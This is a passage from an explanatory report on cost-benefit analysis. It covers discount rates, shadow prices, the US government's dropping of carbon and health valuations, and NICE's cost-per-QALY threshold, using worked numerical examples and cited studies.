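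A higher discount rate makes regulations with distant benefits easier to reject. The title of the order behind the first withdrawal, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", suggests that this was its purpose, although the restored rates were decades old and have their own defenders. After the order, the Environmental Protection Agency removed a link to the 2% guidance from one of its tools, as reported in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data.

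In Britain the rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. HM Treasury ordered the 2026 review after complaints that the rate "unfairly undermines" long-term schemes (Civil Service World, *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*). Freeman and Groom recommended a lower rate, starting at 3%, but based this on slower growth and better evidence about risk. They rejected special rates for poorer regions or for the environment. Analysts should instead give more weight to benefits for people on low incomes, and raise the price of scarce natural goods over time. Cicchetti and his colleagues had proposed this remedy for American water projects half a century earlier.

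The rates decline because future growth is uncertain. If growth might settle permanently at a lower level, the Ramsey rate for the distant future would be lower too. These slow-growth futures carry the most weight in the average because discounting reduces their costs and benefits least.

Development banks use higher rates. The World Bank's 2016 guidance suggested a default of 6%, instead of its customary 10% to 12%. The Asian Development Bank cut its minimum rate of return from 12% to 9% in 2017 and allowed 6% for some projects aimed at poverty, social services or the environment. MCC's hurdle rate is 10%. Faster growth can justify part of the difference. With the values of δ and μ that Freeman and Groom recommend, a country whose consumption grows by 4% a year would have a Ramsey rate of 5.5% before any adjustment for risk.

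| Rate | Road's ratio | Dam's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US regulations, 2023 to 2025: 2% | 1.79 | 2.37 |
| UK review's proposal: 3%, declining | 1.57 | 1.83 |
| UK at present: 3.5%, declining | 1.47 | 1.59 |
| World Bank default: 6% | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| US public spending: 7% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Asian Development Bank: 9% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The 2% row leaves out the later decline in the rate, which would raise the dam's ratio a little further. Using different discount rates within one government can misallocate money, whereas differences between countries do not by themselves, because British and American ministries do not share a budget. To avoid this problem within Britain, Freeman and Groom want a single schedule that also covers health, which HM Treasury now discounts at 1.5%. They would convert health gains to money, let their value grow by about 2% a year, and discount them like everything else.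 The results would hardly change, but officials could see that health is treated differently because its monetary value rises over time.

### Putting risk in the wrong place

Analysts who worry that a project may disappoint sometimes raise its discount rate. This is simple but usually wrong, because a higher rate reduces later benefits more than earlier ones, whatever the risk is.

If the right discount rate is 3% and both the road and the dam are expected to deliver only 80% of their forecast benefits, the correct adjustment is to cut every year's benefits by a fifth. The road's benefit-cost ratio then falls from 1.57 to 1.25 and the dam's from 1.74 to 1.39, so the dam still ranks higher. An analyst could get the same 1.25 for the road by raising the rate to 4.83%, but that would cut the dam's ratio by 35% instead of 20%, to 1.13, and the road would rank higher.

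Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% is like assuming that 3.7% of the remaining benefits disappear each year. That removes 32% of the benefit in year 10, 68% in year 30 and 98% in year 100. This pattern might suit a technology that could become obsolete at any time, but not the risk that a dam's foundations will cost more than planned, which is over when construction ends. A high rate is also a poor defence against optimistic promoters, because it cuts an honest forecast for a long-lived project by more than an inflated one for a short-lived project.

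The risk that a project's benefits will rise and fall with the economy can belong in the discount rate. Some projects, as a toll road might, bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. Uncertainty about the economy grows with time, so an allowance that compounds each year is reasonable. Financial economists measure this exposure by a project's beta, the extent to which its benefits move with total consumption. Freeman and Groom recommend an allowance of 1 percentage point for standard projects. They think HM Treasury's present allowance of 1% combines catastrophe, people's own mortality and obsolescence in unknown proportions, and they would move obsolescence into the estimate of benefits.

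The charge for risk can be negative. A programme against pandemics is most valuable when society is in trouble, so Freeman and Groom propose discounting it at 1.5% for the first 30 years. A benefit of 100 in year 30 is then worth 64 today, compared with 41 at the standard 3%. They would allow other exceptions only with the Treasury's consent, because Britain has little good evidence on the betas of public projects. A single rate for everything else will still overvalue projects that are highly exposed to the economy, but they accept this drawback for simplicity.

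### Companies make the same mistake

Businesses provide more cases, and their investors have a direct interest in getting the rate right. The standard advice is to discount each investment at a rate that reflects its risk, but many companies apply one rate, their average cost of raising money, to all their investments.

Suppose a company has a safe division, whose investors would accept a 6% return, and a risky one, whose investors would require 10%. If it discounts projects in both at 8%, it will reject a safe project that returns 7% and accept a risky one that returns 9%, and both decisions lose value. Over the years it will shift money towards the risky division.

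Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) looked for this drift among diversified American companies in *The WACC Fallacy* (WACC is the weighted average cost of capital). They estimated each division's risk from its industry's beta, a measure of how much share prices move with the stock market, and compared it with the risk of the company's main business. Companies invested more in a secondary division when it was riskier than the main business, as expected if they used a single discount rate. The bias was weaker where the mistake would have been more expensive, which suggests that managers take more care when more is at stake.

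The researchers also studied takeovers, where a company that values a riskier target at its own lower discount rate will tend to pay too much. When companies announced takeovers outside their own industry, the buyers' share prices did better if the buyer was riskier than the target than if it was safer. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers saw investment and share prices rather than the managers' spreadsheets, and a division's growth prospects could also be related to its risk. But the investment and takeover results are both consistent with companies applying their own discount rate to projects with different risks.

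Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the discount rates, or required returns, that companies reported to investors, mostly from transcripts of conference calls, and compared them with the companies' cost of capital. Required returns moved with the cost of capital, but by much less than one for one. As the cost of capital fell over the past two decades, the gap between the two widened, and companies with larger gaps invested less.

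Such a gap also changes which projects a company chooses. Suppose its capital costs 8% but it demands a 15% return. One project costs 100 and pays 30 a year for five years, and another costs 100 and pays 14 a year for 25 years. At 8% their payments have present values of 120 and 149, so the long project is better. At 15% the present values are 101 and 90, so the company approves only the short one.

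Managers may have reasons for a high hurdle rate, such as too few people to run new projects or distrust of their own divisions' forecasts. If distrust is the reason, they are again treating the forecasts' optimism as though it grew with time. Gormsen and Huber also found that companies are slow to adjust their rates to the market, and the US government's 7% has the same weakness. OMB set it in 1992 from returns in earlier decades and has not changed it since, except during the months between the 2023 revision and its withdrawal.

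## Shadow prices

Central bodies usually choose both the discount rate and the shadow prices for other people's projects. *Project appraisal* (Bell, 2017) defines a good's shadow price as the improvement in social welfare if the public sector had one small extra unit of the good.

Market prices differ from the value of goods to the country for several reasons. A tariff raises what buyers pay at home above what the country pays abroad. Where there is unemployment, an employer may pay a full wage to someone who would otherwise have produced very little. A power station pays nothing for the harm its smoke does, and cleaner air has no market price. If a road builder pays 100 for cement and 20 of that is tax, the cement costs the country only 80, because the other 20 goes to the Treasury. Bell points out that a project can therefore work as its engineers promised, make a profit at market prices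 and still leave the country worse off.

### A factory behind a tariff

Suppose a state-owned factory makes goods that sell for 130 at home because a tariff holds the price up. The country could import the same goods for 100 before duty. The factory's inputs cost 60 and are imported duty-free, and its wages come to 50.

| | Market prices | Border prices, full wage | Border prices, labour at 80% | Border prices, labour at 60% |
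|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Labour | −50 | −50 | −40 | −30 |
| Gain | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The factory's market profit of 20 leaves out customs duty. Without the factory, the country would import the goods and the government would collect 30 in duty. The government owns the factory, so it gains the profit but loses the duty, and ends up 10 worse off.

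The last two columns depend on what the workers would otherwise have done. If they would have produced and earned only 30 elsewhere, the factory makes them 20 better off, which turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 10. If they would have produced 40, they gain 10 and the factory breaks even. The project is worth doing only if labour's true cost is below 80% of the wage, and payslips don't show that cost.

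### The Little-Mirrlees method

The Oxford economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees set out rules for calculating shadow prices in a 1968 manual for the OECD and a 1974 book. They designed the rules for developing countries, where tariffs, quotas and idle labour distorted many prices. Little and Mirrlees restated the method and largely stood by it in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (1990).

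Appraisers value traded goods at their border prices. If a project supplies one more unit of something the country imports, the country buys one fewer abroad and saves the import price. If it supplies an export, the country earns the export price. This rule assumes that the volume of trade adjusts. Where a quota fixes the quantity of imports, an extra unit cannot replace an import, and the appraiser has to guess what the government will allow.

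Many things never cross a border, such as electricity, haulage and building work. Little and Mirrlees value these, where possible, at what they cost to produce, with shadow prices for the inputs:

Shadow price of a non-traded good = traded inputs at border prices + non-traded inputs at their shadow prices + labour at the shadow wage

Suppose electricity costs 10 at market prices, of which 4 is for imported fuel, 4 for labour and 2 for local repairs. If fuel is valued at its full price, labour at 60% of the wage and repairs at 80% of their price, the electricity's shadow price is 4 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 8.

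The 80% for repairs is a standard conversion factor, which analysts use when no better rule applies. They estimate it by comparing border prices with home prices for goods where both are known. If a basket worth 100 at the border sells for 125 at home, the factor is 0.8.

The shadow wage is the hardest value to estimate. It starts from the output lost when a worker leaves their present occupation, and then allows for a difference in value between public and private income. In simplified form, with everything at border prices:

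Shadow wage = m + (1 − v) × (w − m)

Here m is the output lost, w is the wage, and v is the value of an extra pound in a worker's hands compared with a pound in the government's. Little and Mirrlees presumed that v was below 1, because a government can invest its money and because raising taxes is costly. In a later paper, they reported that the premium on public income is 20% to 40% in plausible models. They also conceded that the case for a premium is weak where governments spend on things of little value.

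If the factory's workers would otherwise have produced 38, the factory gains 2 when private and public income count equally. With a 25% premium on public income, v is 0.8, the shadow wage is 40.4 and the factory loses 0.4. An analyst who thinks income matters more to poor workers than to the government could set v at 1.2, and the same factory, with the same inputs and output, would then gain 4.4.

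This judgement does not matter for some projects. Suppose another protected factory sells its output for 130, uses inputs that cost 105 at the border, and pays 20 in wages. It makes a profit of 5, but the country could import the finished goods for 100. The factory uses 5 more in foreign exchange than it saves, so the country loses money on it even if its labour is valued at zero. Little and Mirrlees gave the example of carmaking, where their rules would reject any project that used more foreign exchange than importing the cars would.

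Arnold Harberger, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed a rival approach in the same period. He measured value in domestic prices, raised the value of foreign exchange to allow for tariffs, and counted a pound as a pound whoever received it. Used consistently, the two methods can give the same answer. If home prices are 25% above border prices, Harberger would value the 40 of foreign exchange that the first factory saves at 50, which just covers its wages. Little and Mirrlees would instead multiply the wages by 0.8 to get 40, and would also find that the factory breaks even. The results differ when v is not 1, because Harberger's method leaves out such judgements about who gains.

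### Why errors in shadow prices are hard to catch

Shadow wages are hard for reviewers to check because nobody can observe them. Little and Mirrlees admitted that economists had estimated the key values from models of the economy for only one or two countries. Elsewhere analysts borrowed conversion factors from other countries, and the 10% discount rate in common use did not come from "any serious model". Little and Mirrlees called their own recommendation to use simple models of the economy essentially intuitive.

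A mistake in a centrally set value affects every project that uses it. Suppose a road costs 40 in materials and 60 in wages and brings benefits of 118, while a pumping station costs 80 in materials and 20 in wages and brings benefits of 125. If labour's true cost is 90% of the wage, their benefit-cost ratios are 1.26 and 1.28, and the pumping station is slightly better. If the official manual sets the shadow wage at 60% of the wage, the ratios become 1.55 and 1.36. The road now ranks well ahead, and every other labour-intensive scheme in the country gets a similar advantage.

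Using a shadow wage of 60% rather than 90% lowers the shadow price of electricity too, from 9.2 to 8, so schemes that use a lot of power also look better than they should. Projects differ in how much labour and power they use, so the error shifts money from one kind of project to another. It does not average out over many projects, whereas independent mistakes in traffic forecasts might.

According to Bell, the World Bank had almost stopped using shadow prices by the early 1990s. Analysts who use market prices instead are still making a judgement, because they assume that those prices are right. The first factory makes a loss of 10 at border prices but a gain of 20 at market prices.

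### A missing price counts as zero

When analysts cannot agree on a price, they sometimes leave the item out of the total, which has the same effect as pricing it at zero. If the factory's smoke costs its neighbours 15 in illness, the version that gained 10 loses 5 overall, but an appraisal that omits the smoke still shows a gain of 10.

The US government recently stopped pricing two of the largest items in its analyses of regulations, the damage from carbon emissions and the health gains from cleaner air. Since 2008, federal agencies had used a social cost of carbon, meaning the money value of the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025) gives the figure under President Biden as $190 a tonne. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that some members of Congress questioned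 whether the method met federal guidance, while others called the estimates too low.

An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group that maintained the estimate. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies not to put money values on greenhouse gas emissions except in rare cases where the law required it. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) gave uncertainty as the main reason. He listed doubts about how far human emissions are changing the climate, how climate change affects the economy, how fast population and technology will grow, and which discount rate to use. He warned against "balancing highly uncertain dollar figures against more concrete costs".

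### What the omission did to the vehicle analysis

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports EPA's estimate that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055, more than four times what the American transport sector emitted in 2022. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives the repeal's net result in four scenarios, none of which includes a price for those emissions.

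The last column of the table shows the carbon price at which each gain would disappear. The calculation treats the extra emissions as spread evenly over 29 years and discounts them at 3%, the same rate it applies to the money.

| Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | EPA's net result at 3% | Gain disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | All | −$180 billion | No gain at any price |
| Low oil price | All | +$250 billion | $46 a tonne |
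| Official projection | First 2.5 years | +$790 billion | $144 a tonne |
| Low oil price | First 2.5 years | +$920 billion | $168 a tonne |

At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions would cost about $1,040 billion, and all four scenarios would show a loss. The loss in the last scenario is small enough for the timing of emissions to matter. If emissions built up steadily over the period, they would cost about $900 billion at a flat $190 a tonne, and the repeal would roughly break even in that scenario, although the official estimate per tonne also rose for later years.

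A policy could still show a net gain at a lower carbon price. Clark wanted any analysis to count only harm within the United States, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that EPA had not properly compared the benefits of its 2024 power plant rule with domestic costs. If a domestic price were $20 a tonne (an invented figure), the second scenario's gain would fall from $250 billion to $140 billion. There is a real dispute about whose losses the price should include, but counting only domestic harm would still not give a price of zero.

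EPA published the table's figures in dollars, but changing the fuel assumptions alone moves the result by $1,100 billion, which weakens Clark's contrast between uncertain climate damage and concrete costs. The Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* identifies the first row, the only one with a loss, as the one that follows standard practice. Even that row becomes an $89 billion gain at a 7% discount rate, because drivers save on the vehicle first and pay for extra fuel later.

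EPA counted only 2.5 years of fuel in one estimate because car buyers seem to pay for only the first few years of fuel savings. If buyers overlook the rest, the later fuel bills are a real loss and belong in the total. If efficient cars lack other features that buyers want, that drawback offsets the later savings. EPA thought both explanations probably held, and offered the full count and the 2.5-year count as outer bounds. Counting only 2.5 years cuts the estimated cost of the repeal from $1,470 billion to $500 billion at the official fuel prices.

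EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced over $1.3 trillion in savings from cheaper vehicles and fewer chargers but left out the costs, which the analysis had included.

The 2024 analyses, which included climate and health benefits, had found that adopting the standards would bring net gains of about $2,000 billion for cars and lighter trucks and $280 billion for heavy vehicles. The missing prices explain only part of the reversal, because EPA also accounted for weaker demand and the end of tax credits for electric vehicles. A different total might not have changed the decision, because EPA argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set the standards.

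### Power plants and health

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (June 2025) estimated that repealing the standards for power plants would save the industry $19 billion over 22 years, discounted at 3%, and add 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 alone. At $190 a tonne, that year's emissions would cost $23 billion, or about $17 billion after discounting, almost as much as the entire saving.

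EPA still priced health effects at that stage. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposed the repeal, reported in *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025) that the agency's analysis predicted thousands of early deaths and tens of billions of dollars in health costs, none of which appeared in the proposal itself. The American Action Forum's *Trump to Repeal All GHG Regulations on Power Plants* quotes EPA's finding that net benefits were negative when the agency used its economy-wide estimate of costs. EPA still valued carbon at zero, so the health costs alone were enough to make them negative.

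On 12 January 2026, in an analysis of a rule for gas turbines, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone. It said that its past practices had given the public "a false sense of precision" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, 2026) and that it would resume doing so once it trusted the modelling. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health.

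Bryan Hubbell and Alan Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, dispute EPA's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026). They reply that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly endorsed its methods. EPA also doubted the gains from cleaning air that already meets national standards, but Hubbell and Krupnick cite reviews that found no safe threshold for fine particles. Even if there were a threshold, it would justify excluding only the gains below it.

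Their strongest point is that cost estimates are uncertain too. In the turbine analysis, EPA discussed this uncertainty in six lines, concluded that the costs might be overestimated, and still counted them in dollars. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a range, which should include zero only if there might be no benefit.

In September 2026 EPA completed the repeal of most of the power plant standards, and EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion. EPA's much smaller 2025 figure had reused modelling from 2024, and the agency had promised new work because markets and policies had changed. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the health losses are more than double EPA's savings. With climate damage included, it puts the losses from the vehicle and power plant repeals at more than five times the savings. Resources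 for the Future's earlier *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* found that the power plant repeal would have a net cost of $128.9 billion by 2050, counting only health and the industry's finances. Hubbell, a co-author of the November estimate, once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for valuing health gains, so the estimate is not an independent test of the approach EPA has dropped.

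Restoring the missing prices does not always reverse a result. In 2024 EPA tightened limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that EPA estimated at the time $300 million in health benefits, $130 million in climate benefits and $860 million in costs to companies. On those figures, repealing the rule still produces a net gain of $430 million when the benefits are counted, compared with $860 million when they are left out.

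The omission also makes federal analyses inconsistent. The transport department still values preventing a death at $13.7 million when it appraises a safer railway crossing, but preventing a death through cleaner air adds nothing to the total in EPA's analysis. A government that acted on both analyses would spend heavily to prevent deaths at crossings and pass over cheaper ways to prevent them by cleaning the air.

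### Whether some things should have a price

Some critics of cost-benefit analysis would welcome the removal of these prices, but for different reasons from Clark's. They think people should not trade a life, a species or a wild landscape for cheaper petrol, and that pricing such things presents them as tradeable. They also argue that prices based on what people would pay give more weight to richer people, and that people may have a right not to be poisoned, whatever it costs to protect them.

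Defenders of the method reply that every decision implies a price anyway. Suppose a ministry refuses a $5 million crash barrier that would prevent one death, and approves a $20 million junction that would also prevent one. It has implicitly valued a life at less than $5 million in one place and at least $20 million in another. The money for the junction would have bought four such barriers, so three more people die than necessary. England's drug appraiser avoids this particular inconsistency by using an explicit price for a year of health.

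The reply is strongest when the same budget could buy more of the same thing, and weaker when officials decide on other grounds. For example, if EPA had no legal power to regulate, repealing the vehicle standards implies nothing about what it thinks a tonne of carbon costs. An implied price is also only a limit. Approving the repeal solely because of the $250 billion scenario would imply a carbon price below $46 a tonne, but that price could be $45 or zero.

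Officials can respect the objection without treating the unpriced item as worthless by reporting the number of deaths or tonnes of carbon alongside the money total and saying how much weight they gave them. EPA has promised to keep reporting tonnes of particles and ozone-forming gases. Readers will find tonnes of pollutant much harder to weigh against dollars than deaths, because the harm depends on where the pollution goes and who breathes it.

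## A wrong price applied to a whole budget: drug appraisal in England

England's drug appraiser publishes the price it puts on health and applies it to most new medicines, so the harm from a wrong shadow price is easier to estimate there than in public works. The government set up the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in 1999 to recommend which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should provide. Once NICE recommends a new drug, the law requires local NHS bodies to fund it, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Their budgets do not automatically rise to match, so they have to spend less on something else.

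NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at half that quality of life counts as 0.5. Compared with the treatment patients would otherwise get, NICE's committees divide a drug's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. They then compare the result with a threshold, which for over twenty years was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

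### The threshold as a shadow price

Health economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis, because it measures benefits in years of health rather than money. The threshold turns it into a cost-benefit test:

Net benefit = threshold × QALYs gained − extra cost

Suppose a drug costs £12,000 more per patient than existing treatment and adds 0.5 of a QALY, or £24,000 per QALY. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £15,000 and the net benefit is £3,000. At £20,000, the gain is worth £10,000 and the net benefit is −£2,000. A drug's net benefit is positive exactly when its cost per QALY is below the threshold.

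When the budget is fixed, the threshold should be the cost per QALY of the care that the drug displaces. If the NHS spends £30 million on drugs that cost £30,000 per QALY, patients gain 1,000 QALYs. If the displaced care produces a QALY for every £15,000, the same money would have produced 2,000 there, so funding the drugs causes a net loss of 1,000 QALYs even though they passed the NHS's test.

People may well value a year of health at far more than £15,000. That would be a reason to give the NHS a bigger budget, because the extra money could buy health for less than people think it is worth. But it would not justify raising the threshold within the existing budget, because each purchase would still displace care that produces a QALY for £15,000.

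A wrong threshold shifts money between new drugs and the rest of the NHS, most of which is never tested against a threshold. It does not change how drugs rank against one another, because the error is the same for all drugs that are held to the same threshold.

The threshold also affects prices. The promoter in the earlier model could pass the hurdle only by inflating an estimate or improving the project, but a drug company can also lower its price. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, it can charge up to £15,000 extra for a drug that adds 0.5 of a QALY. At a threshold of £15,000, it can charge only £7,500 extra.

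### What existing care yields

NICE did not derive its range from evidence about displaced care. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* finds the basis for such figures unclear, though they seem to be based partly on estimates of what people would pay for better health.

Karl Claxton, an economist at the University of York, and his colleagues tried to measure the cost of a QALY in existing care. They compared how much local NHS bodies spend on each type of disease and estimated how far deaths fall as spending rises, adjusting for the extra money that sicker areas receive. They then converted the change in deaths into QALYs, which required assumptions about quality of life because death records don't cover pain or disability.

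An early version of the work estimated the cost at £18,317 per QALY for 2007/8. The 2015 report's estimate for the same year was £12,936, almost 30% lower because of changes in method alone. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, which examines the uncertainty in these figures, reports that later studies covering 2003/4 to 2012/13 gave ranges of £5,000 to £15,000 and £5,000 to £10,000. The same core group of researchers produced all these estimates. The health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments, so two parts of the same health system value a QALY differently.

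### Twenty years of recommended drugs

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, estimated how the gap between the two prices had affected population health. They studied 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, each first appraised within five years of its licence, and took the health gain and extra cost from 339 appraisals. They estimated how many patients received each drug by dividing the quantity sold by the usual dose and length of treatment.

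About 19.8 million patients received the drugs and gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost to the NHS of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services, so the net loss was 1.25 million. In 69% of the appraisals, the drug displaced more health than it produced.

The drugs cost an average of £20,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's range, so a committee could have followed its own rule throughout and still reduced the nation's health. The table shows the result for other costs of a QALY in existing care.

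| Cost of a QALY in existing care | QALYs forgone | Net effect of the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7.5 million | −3.8 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.8 million | About zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

The sign of the result therefore depends on whether existing care costs more or less than £20,000 per QALY, and all the estimates above are below that.

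The losses were concentrated in a few types of drug. Cancer drugs, with a median cost of £30,000 per QALY, accounted for a net loss of 0.87 million QALYs. Drugs for infections had a median cost of £6,478 per QALY and produced a net gain.

Part of the cancer result reflects deliberate exceptions. From 2009 NICE accepted up to £50,000 per QALY for some drugs that extend the lives of people close to death. If existing care costs £15,000 per QALY, paying £50,000 values these patients' health 3.3 times as highly as that of the patients who lose out, some of whom may also be dying. In 2010 NICE recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY, which on the same assumption means giving up 2.88 QALYs for each one gained. Naci and colleagues cite surveys that found no public support for such priorities. Committees also made allowances for novelty, and *Innovation as a value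 in healthcare priority-setting* found that innovation played a meaningful part in 151 of 320 appraisals up to 2018.

The researchers took the figures for health gains from appraisal documents, many of them partly blacked out. NICE refused a freedom-of-information request for some of the missing figures, so the researchers filled the gaps from other sources. When a committee gave a range for a drug's cost per QALY, they used the lowest figure. They also accepted NICE's forecasts of long-term benefit, although most cancer drugs have no evidence of longer survival when NICE assesses them. Both choices probably understated the loss. But they left out the money that companies repay to the government, which makes the drugs look more expensive than they were.

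### Replies from industry and its defenders

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the companies' trade body, pointed to those repayments in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* It also argued that access to medicines improves patients' health and attracts investment. For the drugs to break even at £15,000 per QALY, companies would have had to repay about £19 billion of the £75.1 billion. Naci and colleagues judged that repayment rates in those years were too low to change the result much.

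*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) raises more detailed objections in reply to a later study that relied on the same evidence about existing care. It argues that the estimates describe average effects across local health systems in the past, and that managers who expect tighter budgets could cut their least useful services instead. If they cut only services that cost £30,000 per QALY, a drug at the same cost per QALY would displace no more health than it brought. But the estimates come from what local bodies achieved with more or less money, so they already reflect how well managers chose in the past, and the objection holds only if managers choose better in future.

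Another objection is that prices often fall by more than 90% when a patent ends, and the NHS then has the drug cheaply for as long as doctors prescribe it. Suppose a drug brings 1 QALY a year, at £30,000 for ten years under patent and at £3,000 afterwards. If existing care produces a QALY for every £15,000, the NHS loses a net 1 QALY in each of the first ten years and gains 0.8 in each later one. It breaks even after 12.5 years of cheap supply, or about 15 if future health counts for 1.5% less each year, the Treasury's present rate for health. A drug replaced by better treatments before then causes a net loss. Only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper copies by 2020, and cutting those drugs' costs by 90% did not turn the overall loss into a gain. But Naci and colleagues left out patients treated after 2020, so their study does not show how much health the NHS will eventually gain from the lower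 prices.

Defenders of higher prices also argue that revenue from current drugs funds research into new ones. Britain is a small part of the world market, but if every small country assumed that its payments made no difference, companies would do too little research. This is a real problem, but it does not follow that £30,000 per QALY is the right payment. Naci and colleagues cite work suggesting that a price consistent with £15,000 per QALY or less would usually be enough to balance patients' health against innovation. The critics reply that this conclusion depends on the same disputed estimates of displaced care.

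### Who pays for the analysis

A drug's manufacturer usually submits the analysis that NICE considers, and outside academics review it. The review matters because company-funded studies tend to reach more favourable results.

*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006) examined 494 studies published up to the end of 2001. About half of their 1,433 ratios were below $20,000 per QALY, and industry-funded studies were more likely to report ratios below that threshold and two higher ones. According to John-Baptiste and Bell's *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (2010), industry-funded studies had more than double the odds of reporting a ratio below $20,000. If 45% of independently funded studies reported such a ratio, doubling the odds would raise the share to 62%. Studies with better methods were less likely to report ratios this low.

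Xie and Zhou (2022) found the same pattern in a registry of more than 8,000 analyses. Industry-funded studies were more likely to have cost-effectiveness ratios below thresholds of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000 per QALY.

Neither study can show that a sponsor distorted a particular result. Companies may pay for analyses mainly when they expect a drug to do well, or leave disappointing results unpublished. They can also legitimately set a price that brings the ratio just under the threshold.

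Overestimates of a drug's benefit add to the harm from a high threshold. If the £12,000 drug adds 0.4 of a QALY and not the 0.5 the company estimates, it costs £30,000 per QALY. With existing care producing a QALY for every £15,000, treating each patient causes a net loss of 0.4 of a QALY, compared with 0.3 on the company's figures. Reviewers who corrected the estimate would reduce the error, but a drug costing £30,000 per QALY could still pass at the top of NICE's range.

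### Raising the price in a trade deal

Most of the evidence implied a lower threshold, but in December 2025 the government agreed to a higher one as part of a deal with the United States. Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on imported medicines, and drug companies had abandoned or paused nearly £2 billion of planned investment in Britain that year, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Britain promised to spend more on new drugs in return for at least three years without American tariffs on its medicines.

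NICE's cost-effectiveness range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY from April 2026, for new medicines only. NICE said the aim was to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy, and the government also wanted to secure patients' access to medicines. Neither reason implies that existing care had become more expensive per QALY, the change that would justify a higher shadow price under a fixed budget. *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, published by the health economics research organisation OHE, welcomed the first change to the range in twenty years but called for a more transparent and systematic way to set it.

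The deal raises prices in other ways too. NICE will use a new scale to convert patients' answers about their health into QALYs. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill expect the scale to give larger QALY gains for the same benefit. If it raised a drug's measured gain from 0.5 to 0.55 of a QALY (an invented figure), and the limit per QALY rose from £30,000 to £35,000, the most the drug's maker could charge would rise from £15,000 to £19,250, or 28%. The share of sales that companies repay to the government fell from 23% in 2025 to 14.5%.

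NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expected the higher threshold to add only three to five. Most of the money may therefore go on higher prices for drugs that would have been approved anyway. Suppose each of 70 drugs brings 1,000 QALYs and every company charges the maximum. Raising the limit by £5,000 per QALY then costs £350 million and displaces 23,300 QALYs, with no health gain in return. Four extra drugs that also bring 1,000 QALYs each would cost £140 million and displace 9,300 QALYs. The higher prices for the first 70 drugs cause about four-fifths of the total net loss of 28,700 QALYs. The real figures will be smaller because not all companies charge the maximum, but the higher limit can raise the prices of far more drugs than it adds.

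Cross and colleagues estimated that the cost to the English NHS would be £44.7 billion by 2036 if the government meets its target of doubling spending on new medicines as a share of national income. They estimated that diverting this money from other care would lead to 229,000 additional deaths, or one for about every £195,000, although elsewhere in the same article they use £153,000 per death.

The 2026 reply objects that this calculation gives no value to the medicines the money will buy. The criticism is fair, but even if every extra pound bought new health at £35,000 per QALY, it would replace only 43% of what existing care could have produced at £15,000, before counting lower prices after patents end. The reply also applies the method to the recent pay settlement for resident doctors in England and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a result it presents as absurd. Pay rises do use money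 that could have funded care, so the comparison does not refute the method. But it shows that a total for deaths means little without an estimate of what the spending achieved and what would have happened otherwise. Without the pay settlement, doctors might have kept striking or left the country, and without the drug deal, Britain might have faced tariffs and later launches of new drugs.

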